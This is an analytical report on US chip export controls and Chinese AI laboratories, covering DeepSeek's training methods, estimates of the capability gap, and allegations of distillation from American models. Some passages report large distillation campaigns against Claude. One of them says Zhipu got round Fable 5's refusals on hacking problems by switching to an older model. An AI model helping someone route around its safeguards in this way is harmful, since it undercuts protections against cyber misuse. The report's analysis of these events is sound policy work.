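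YMTC is the best evidence that a restriction can hasten self-reliance. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2022, which cut it off from American equipment and set it back badly. It then worked closely with Chinese toolmakers, and more than half of its equipment is now reportedly Chinese. But YMTC makes flash memory, which was an unusually favourable case. Manufacturers increase flash memory's capacity by stacking more layers, which depends mainly on machines that deposit and etch material, and Chinese companies already made reasonably good ones. SMIC needs much finer patterns, and no Chinese company sells a machine that matches the extreme-ultraviolet equipment of the Dutch company ASML.

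The market for chipmaking equipment shows the same difference. Sales by China's five largest toolmakers grew at an average annual rate of 36% in the seven quarters after mid-2024, or about 70% in total, while sales in China by the five largest foreign toolmakers fell slightly. The controls probably contributed to this, because a factory that may lose its foreign spare parts has good reason to try a domestic machine. But foreign companies still hold about three-quarters of the market, and Naura, the most successful Chinese toolmaker, makes almost every kind of machine except the ones that print circuit patterns onto wafers.

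## How have Chinese AI laboratories fared under the chip controls?

Chinese AI laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu mainly lost suppliers under the chip controls, unlike Huawei, which gained customers. The laboratories have still stayed fairly close behind the American leaders. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model did so well that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

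### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the October 2022 controls. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run used 2,048 H800 chips for a little under two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, this came to about $5.6 million. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and experiments from this figure, though many news stories reported it as the cost of developing the model.

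Much of the saving came from a design known as a "mixture of experts". V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but they are divided among many small networks. The model uses only a few of these networks for each token (a word or part of a word), so about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

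6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute, but would probably also have been more capable.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which can double a chip's speed but increases rounding errors. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. DeepSeek also compressed the data that a running model stores about the text so far. The same method had cut this memory by 93% in an earlier DeepSeek model.

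These methods save compute or memory on any chip. Other methods dealt with the H800's main weakness, its slow links to other chips. Two H800s in the same server can exchange 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for two H100s. Developers often split one calculation between several chips, which then have to swap results constantly. DeepSeek's engineers avoided this during training because the links were too slow.

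They also had to limit the traffic between servers, where the links are slower still. They let the model send each token to experts on at most four servers, and wrote low-level software that moved data while the chips were calculating. The software used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. Without this overlap, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. Owners of H100s also have slow links between servers, so only part of this work was a response to the export controls.

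R1 was a version of V3 that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. The engineers gave it mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. They had the model write a group of answers to each problem and compared each answer's score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers were right, the training pushed the model towards those four and, more weakly, away from the other twelve. This comparison replaced the second model, often as large as the first, that developers usually train to predict how well each attempt will do. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that this extra training cost $294,000.

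### Why both sides cite DeepSeek

Critics of the controls see DeepSeek as proof that a shortage of chips leads to better methods. Training estimates from Epoch AI partly support this view. The American company xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3, which was announced two months earlier. But an updated V3 scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, against 138.7 for Grok 3, and the margins of error overlap. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

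Supporters of the controls cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. If Liang was right, some of DeepSeek's savings in 2024 came from catching up with methods that American companies already used.

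The main ideas were also older than the shortage. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts models years before the controls, and the French company Mistral released one in December 2023. The controls may still explain why DeepSeek's engineers worked so hard on these ideas.

The best Chinese developers seem to have been unusually good at training models with little compute. Alibaba released a model in July 2025 that scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with about the same compute, scored 139.6 in August. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot's Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in computing efficiency. OpenAI did train gpt-oss-120b, a fairly strong model, with only slightly more compute than DeepSeek's V3. The estimates also leave out any help Chinese developers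 got from the outputs of American models.

None of this shows how DeepSeek would have done with more chips, or under the stricter controls that followed.

### The models of 2026

For most of 2025 the Chinese laboratories' training runs hardly grew. DeepSeek kept building on V3, and Epoch AI estimates that its September 2025 model had taken 3.8 × 10^24 operations in total, 12% more than V3. Moonshot's and Zhipu's best models that autumn took a little over 4 × 10^24. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of money would explain much of this difference.

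The models then became much larger. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out between the two and topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task by itself. Within about four months, three companies had each produced the best Chinese model at the time, so China's position no longer depends on DeepSeek alone.

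Kimi K3's performance compared with the leading American models varies widely by task. In a test where people compare web pages built by different models, it scored 1,679, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it got about 39% right, while some American models got close to 90%.

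Kimi K3 was also well behind in tests of hacking ability by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models. It completed all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion in one of ten attempts, whereas the best American models did so in six or seven. It scored 32% on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, up from 24% for GLM-5.2 a month earlier. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got less help from those models.

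Chinese models had been much cheaper to use than American ones. In an earlier British test, one long attempt at the same intrusion cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3's price advantage is much smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

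By November 2026 some laboratories were behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027.

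Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, Zhipu was delayed but also developed a more efficient design, as the theories of scarcity would predict.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is unusually direct evidence of how much the chips matter to a Chinese laboratory, because it compares the same company with and without them. But the forecast comes from unnamed people, and the rule does not ban rentals outright.

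### The turn to open weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish the weights of leading models, though Moonshot and Zhipu used to keep more of their work closed. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from a single family in 2024. Jin and colleagues suggest that the American controls encouraged this openness. A company that may lose access to foreign chips or models has more reason to want a model it can run and modify itself.

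Publishing a model's weights also lets outside developers improve it. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that other developers had made from them. The best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, especially among small models. This free research is valuable to a laboratory that cannot run many experiments of its own.

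But the Chinese government was promoting open collaboration as early as 2015, and it made open source part of its national digital strategy in the five-year plan that began in 2021. The controls could at most have strengthened an existing policy. Laboratories also had a commercial reason to publish their models, since free weights are a quick way for a little-known company to win users abroad.

Jin and colleagues tried to measure the controls' contribution by counting forks, or copies, of code projects. Around American policy events, forks increased more in the Chinese data than in the American data, by about one extra fork per language-model project every eight weeks. They also compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, which helps rule out a general rise in Chinese programming activity as the explanation.

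The study combined four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The CHIPS Act is not an export control and mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States, but the difference was largest around the export controls. DeepSeek released V3 a little over three weeks after the December 2024 controls, within the five weeks that the study covers, so some of the Chinese activity in those weeks may have been excitement about V3.

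A more serious problem is that Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were. They assigned every fork before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. They do not state the time zone, but GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, uses universal time in its public records. If they did the same, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but also include the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. Worldwide enthusiasm for language models would then raise the Chinese series more than the American one, because the Chinese series covers three times as many hours. The Chinese increase was about twelve times as large as the American one, so the extra hours alone probably do not explain the difference, but much of the Chinese increase could have come from developers in India or Europe.

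Jin and colleagues also looked at research papers on topics such as compressing models and training them with less compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese output of such papers rose relative to American output. However, the researchers compared the number of these papers, not their share of each country's AI research. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers in a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's output then doubles to 2,000 papers, including 200 on efficiency, and American output stays the same, China's lead in efficiency papers rises from zero to 100, even though efficiency still accounts for 10% of its AI papers.

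China's AI research grew much faster than America's in these years, which could account for a good part of the increase. The study also counts a paper once for each author, so larger Chinese teams would raise the figure too. DeepSeek's engineering work with the H800 is better evidence that the controls changed what Chinese researchers worked on, though it comes from only one company.

### How many months behind?

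Most estimates of the capability gap take the best Chinese model at a given time and measure how much earlier an American model was equally good. Epoch AI does this for every day since 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In its data through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, fourteen months after OpenAI released it. The narrowest gap was four months.

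CAISI (2026), the American institute, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It treated AI models like students taking an exam and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The institute scored the models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

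The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. V4 Pro did well on public tests, scoring 96% or 97% on mathematics competitions, but on a private programming test it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and some of the questions may end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

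Some analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing Chinese models with American ones. The results are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

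UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only hacking skills, giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, as well as longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the long ones. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But it warned that open models might not match the large jump American companies had made in April 2026, and Kimi K3's results in July suggest that they had not yet done so.

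| Source | Comparison | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models, from January 2026 | The same index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | Public and private tests in five subjects | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking tests only | 4 to 7 |
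| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Other analysts compare scores directly. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret. If two models score 96% and 99% on an easy test, they are three points apart, but the weaker one makes four times as many mistakes.

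After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, and at least four. The mathematics and hacking results fit Mowshowitz's estimate better than Fedasiuk's claim.

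By late November opinion had shifted again, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. This is a forecast, not a test result, so it isn't evidence that the gap has already grown. Nine months would also be only slightly longer than the gap the American institute measured in April.

### Why the gap does not settle the question

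These estimates show no steady trend since the controls began. The gap shrank between early 2024 and the release of R1 in January 2025, and has since varied with the test and with which company had most recently released a model. The gap might have closed completely if Chinese laboratories had been free to buy chips, so the fact that it did not grow does not prove the claim critics sometimes make, that the controls sped China up or at least failed.

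Part of the gap also predated the controls. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before BIS restricted the chips, although it did not release the model until March 2023. Chinese companies began seriously trying to match it after ChatGPT appeared. Some of the later narrowing therefore came from late starters catching up, which would probably have happened under any export policy.

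Followers also have advantages, because they know which methods have worked and can train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the spread of distillation could weaken the chip controls. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish abilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. A small gap between Chinese and American models may mean that China's own research has become faster, or only that American advances reach China quickly.

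Measuring the gap in months or years is misleading when progress speeds up. Suppose American models gain 10 points a year on some index and Chinese models are 10 points behind, a gap of one year. If both then start gaining 20 points a year, the Chinese models stay 10 points behind, but after six months the gap has fallen to half a year. China would seem to be catching up even though the difference in ability had not changed. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

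A growing gap would be equally ambiguous. American companies have been spending far more on data centres than Chinese ones and use their own best models to speed up their research, so they would probably have pulled ahead somewhat even if China could buy the same chips. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the cause may be the American companies' measures against distillation, which began to work at about the same time as the November rule on rented chips.

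The rule may make it easier to judge how much the chips mattered. Existing rental deals need licences from mid-February 2027, and some Chinese laboratories rent much more of their compute abroad than others. If those laboratories slow down more than rivals with chips at home, and all of them face the same obstacles to distillation, the difference would be a fairer measure of the chips' effect than the gap in months between China and the United States.

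## Does losing access to foreign AI models slow research?

Chinese laboratories rely on American AI models as well as American chips. They train their own models on the American models' answers, use American models to write code, and compare their own products with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily tried to end Chinese access well before the US government restricted two models in June 2026. Neither company succeeded completely, so nobody has yet seen how a leading Chinese laboratory would perform without American models.

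### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the technical version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. If the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "cat", 25% "dog" and 5% "fox", developers train the student to reproduce all three numbers.

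Outsiders who use a hosted model usually see only its text, so they train the student to predict the teacher's words. If the teacher answered a question x with the words y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the student's probability for each word, given the question and the words before it. Developers use the same formula when they train a model on ordinary web pages, but distillation lets them choose the questions and get good answers to them. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. A teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts.

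The method can work with little data. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

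In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for R1 itself, brought the model to 47% on a mathematics competition. Distillation, using about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, brought it to 72.6% with much less computation. But DeepSeek added that going beyond the stronger model's level might still require better base models and more reinforcement learning, so distillation is mainly a way of catching up.

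### What the American companies allege

Distillation is generally legal, and American companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese laboratories distilling American models in violation of the owners' terms of service. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, and that in September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

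Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three laboratories: 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. A September report by Anthropic (2026) gave much higher counts. They cover periods of different lengths, so the table also shows rough daily averages.

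| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their customers' requests without telling the customers, and kept at least some of the answers for training.

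In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. They called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it made their development much faster and cheaper. They also accused DeepSeek of using distillation to train both V3 and R1.

DeepSeek had already said in the *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's answers in V3's basic training, but that the web pages it used contained many of them. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but had made no concrete commitments.

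Some American companies also object to the campaign against distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a standard development method with taking data without permission (Caixin Global, 2026). A Chinese compliance specialist told the outlet that the accusers had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. The export controls did not cover distillation either, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

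OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic campaigns for export controls. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the think tank SCSP, treats the exchange counts as allegations. Still, a company can see its own traffic, and Anthropic's reports are detailed enough that it seems very likely that Chinese laboratories used Claude on a large scale. It is much harder to know how much this improved their models.

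### How much is it worth?

The number of exchanges a lab has with Anthropic's models is a poor guide to how good the lab's own models are. Anthropic's February figures attributed almost 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek released the best Chinese model two months later. DeepSeek may have had other exchanges that Anthropic missed, or used other companies' models more.

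If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens. That is only 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3, so the exchanges could not have replaced the basic training that takes most of the compute. But they are nearly 200 times as many examples as DeepSeek needed to greatly improve the small model in its experiment, so distilled data could matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks.

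A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP notes that benchmark scores can't show how much progress came from distillation and how much from the developers' own work. ASIS International reports that a White House memo raised the possibility that distilled models only appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks. That could explain why Chinese models' results differ between public and private tests, but so could tuning to the public tests.

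American officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July. Researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies' September report alleged that Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot could have both innovated and used that data, since a laboratory can design a new kind of model and still train it partly on another model's answers.

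Anthropic argues that Chinese progress does not prove that chip controls have failed, because much of it came from distilling American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit that too. If Anthropic is right about how much distillation contributed, Chinese research under the controls has been slower than it appears from China's models, and blocking distillation should slow it further.

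### What happened when the companies tightened their defences

Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder during 2026. For example, Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's answers on hacking problems, but gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

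Other developers also switched to another company's models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese companies turned to Google's models after its rivals cracked down on distillation. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation.

The defences still seem to have had some effect. The unnamed source in The Business Times said they were partly responsible for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The new rule on rented chips came into force in the same month and may also have contributed, but the delay is the most direct evidence so far that losing access to an American teacher model slows a Chinese laboratory.

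Even under a complete block, the laboratories could distil from open-weight models. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that these may be easier to learn from, because developers can modify them. But the best open models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Moonshot could distil from DeepSeek's model, for example, but that would not give it abilities that only American models have.

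### Help with research, and something to aim at

Chinese laboratories also use American models to write code and help with research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its model-training software and to study new model designs. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu used it to judge its own models' answers and to filter training data.

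How much a laboratory would lose depends on how good its next best tool is. Suppose Claude makes the laboratory's engineers 60% more productive, and the best Chinese model makes them 40% more productive. Switching would reduce their output to 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%, of its former level. With no AI tool, it would fall to 62.5%. These percentages are invented, but a similar calculation applies to any cutoff, and the loss is small wherever a good domestic model exists.

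Access to a rival's model also lets a laboratory compare its own model with it. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Losing this comparison probably slows research less than losing the training data or the programming help, because independent testers publish detailed results for every major model.

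### OpenAI's block in July 2024

OpenAI had never officially offered its services in mainland China, but Chinese developers were using its programming interface (API). In June 2024 it told them that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu quickly offered to move these developers to their own models. Zhipu promised 150 million free tokens to those who switched, and Baidu offered free migration.

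The block gave Chinese companies a chance to win customers, but probably not much money. They had just fought a price war in which Alibaba cut one model's price by 97% and Baidu made two of its models free. Chinese rules already required companies to register public AI services, which kept most foreign models out of consumer products. Microsoft continued to supply OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through its Azure cloud service.

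No public figures show how many developers lost access, how many accepted the Chinese offers or whether their work suffered. DeepSeek released V3 less than six months after the block. But it had published the main ideas behind the model in May 2024, before OpenAI announced the block, so the block can't have prompted that work.

### Anthropic's ownership rule in September 2025

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China either, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries abroad. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever the organisation operates. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu again offered to take over the customers.

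The rule ended legal access to Claude for Chinese-owned businesses in places such as Singapore. All the exchanges in the table took place months later, so the rule did not cut off the laboratories. It may therefore have done more to stop ordinary companies, which did not want to break the rules, than to stop the AI developers it was partly aimed at. Nobody has published how many customers left or which models they chose instead.

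### Google in China and ChatGPT in Italy

Economists have studied two earlier cases in which people suddenly lost an information tool. Both tools were much weaker than today's models, and users had substitutes for both.

In 2014 the Chinese government blocked Google's search engine and its other services. In *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang compared patents by inventors in mainland China with those by similar inventors in nearby economies, before and after the block. They found that the Chinese inventors drew on knowledge closer to their own fields after the block, and that the economic value of their patents fell relative to that of the other group. The Chinese inventors could still use Baidu, a Chinese search engine, but it was worse at finding foreign technical work. Google has remained blocked, and the study measured the effects over years rather than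 days.

The Chinese government imposed other internet restrictions in those years, which could explain part of the difference. The finding is still a useful warning for AI, because the harm was hard to see. Inventors kept filing patents but looked less widely for ideas.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was far shorter. The country's data protection authority announced it on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, as many found ways around the ban.

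A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky found more mixed effects using daily data on more than 36,000 users. They report in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been spending time on the AI's wrong or unhelpful answers before the ban.

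Italians could still use other AI tools during the ban, including GitHub's programming assistant. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions and wrote short pieces of code, whereas the models Alibaba used in 2026 could carry out long software projects. A team that has handed such projects to a model would probably lose more than the Italian programmers did. A two-day dip is also weak evidence of how a cutoff lasting years would affect research.

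### Lost help and new customers

But a cutoff also brings domestic developers more customers. Even customers who pay nothing seem to be valuable. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved users' sessions with its own model and used them, with Claude's help, to make training data. Businesses that build software around a domestic model are also less likely to switch to another model later.

But serving customers takes chips, so a lab that is short of them may have to choose between answering more requests and training its next model. Chip controls therefore reduce the benefit Chinese developers get when an American company leaves the market.

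The size of both effects depends on how good the domestic models are. If they are nearly as good as the American ones, a cutoff costs researchers little, and domestic developers also gain little because many customers would have chosen their cheaper models anyway. If they are much worse, domestic developers gain a captive market, but their own engineers lose a tool they cannot replace. A cutoff should slow research most in the second case, at least until the new revenue has paid for a better domestic model.

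Over several years, laboratories could also find other sources of training data. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The newsletter Interconnected expects Chinese companies to meet the demand for data as American ones do, and considers the loss of distillation a temporary setback. It thinks independent laboratories would suffer most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. Yet DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, which made the best Chinese models of 2026, are all independent, so a setback to independent laboratories alone could hold back China's most advanced research for a while.

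## When one company complies and its rivals do not, who gains?

When a restriction covers a single company, its customers can move to another supplier in the same country. The letter that BIS sent Anthropic in June 2026, for example, did not bind OpenAI or Google. The controls on AI chips, by contrast, cover every American supplier, so a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia cannot buy an equivalent chip from AMD. Foreign suppliers should therefore gain far more customers from an industry-wide restriction than from one on a single company, though more customers may not speed up their research.

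### Where the customers go

Competition economists use the diversion ratio, the share of a withdrawn product's customers who move to a given rival. Multiplying it by the withdrawn product's market share gives the rival's gain.

Suppose an American company serves 40% of the customers in foreign markets, other American companies serve another 40%, and foreign suppliers serve the remaining 20%. If only the first company has to withdraw and a quarter of its customers move to foreign suppliers, those suppliers gain 0.25 × 40 = 10 percentage points of market share. If all the American companies have to withdraw, and 90% of their customers move to foreign suppliers while the rest stop using AI, the foreign suppliers gain 0.9 × 80 = 72 points.

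| Supplier | Before | One company withdraws | All American companies withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American company | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Other American companies | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| Foreign suppliers | 20% | 30% | 92% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 8% |

In the first case the other American companies gain three times as many customers as the foreign ones. The company that withdraws loses its whole foreign market, but the American industry keeps 70 of its 80 points.

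The ratio of a quarter is an assumption. If customers spread over the remaining suppliers in proportion to market share, a third would go abroad, since foreign suppliers hold 20 of the remaining 60 points. Customers who had chosen one American model might well prefer another, which would lower the ratio. But customers who lose a product to a government order, rather than to a bankruptcy, may worry that the next order will cover an American replacement too, which could raise it.

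Foreign suppliers also need the capacity to serve new customers, which Huawei lacked when Nvidia's shipments to China fell. Running AI models also takes chips, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. With so much less compute, Chinese companies would struggle to serve most of the world's AI users, even if those users preferred them.

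Open-weight models avoid this limit because customers can run them on their own chips or on rented American ones. A bank that replaces a withdrawn American model with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 may pay Moonshot nothing and send it no data. Moonshot would then gain little it could use for research, even though the American developer had lost a customer.

### From customers to research

New customers can help a developer's research by bringing in revenue and usage data, and by making the company more attractive to investors and job candidates. Some of these benefits arrive much sooner than others.

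A developer that charges by the token earns more on the day a customer switches to it, but its research may not benefit until much later, because it usually plans its research budget months ahead and may wait a long time for any chips it orders. Chinese laboratories may be unable to buy the chips at all, however much they earn.

Usage data also starts to arrive immediately. Developers can learn from the tasks users set and the answers they reject, but customers mostly see the resulting improvements after the next round of training, typically some months later. A few weeks of extra traffic may add little if the developer already has plenty of users with similar requests.

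Investors can react within a day if a company's shares trade publicly, but a private company may take months to raise new money, which it then has to spend on data centres and staff. Recruitment is probably the slowest part, because researchers have to hear that a company's prospects have improved, leave their jobs and sometimes move country. A change in the market might therefore take a year or more to affect what a laboratory can do.

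A short interruption may therefore end before it affects a rival's research. In the example, foreign suppliers' share rises from 20% to 30%, so their revenue rises by half if every customer pays the same. A foreign laboratory with sales of $500 million a year would take in an extra $250 million a year while this lasted. If the American company came back after three weeks and all its customers returned, the laboratory would have gained about $14 million in revenue, before the cost of serving the extra customers.

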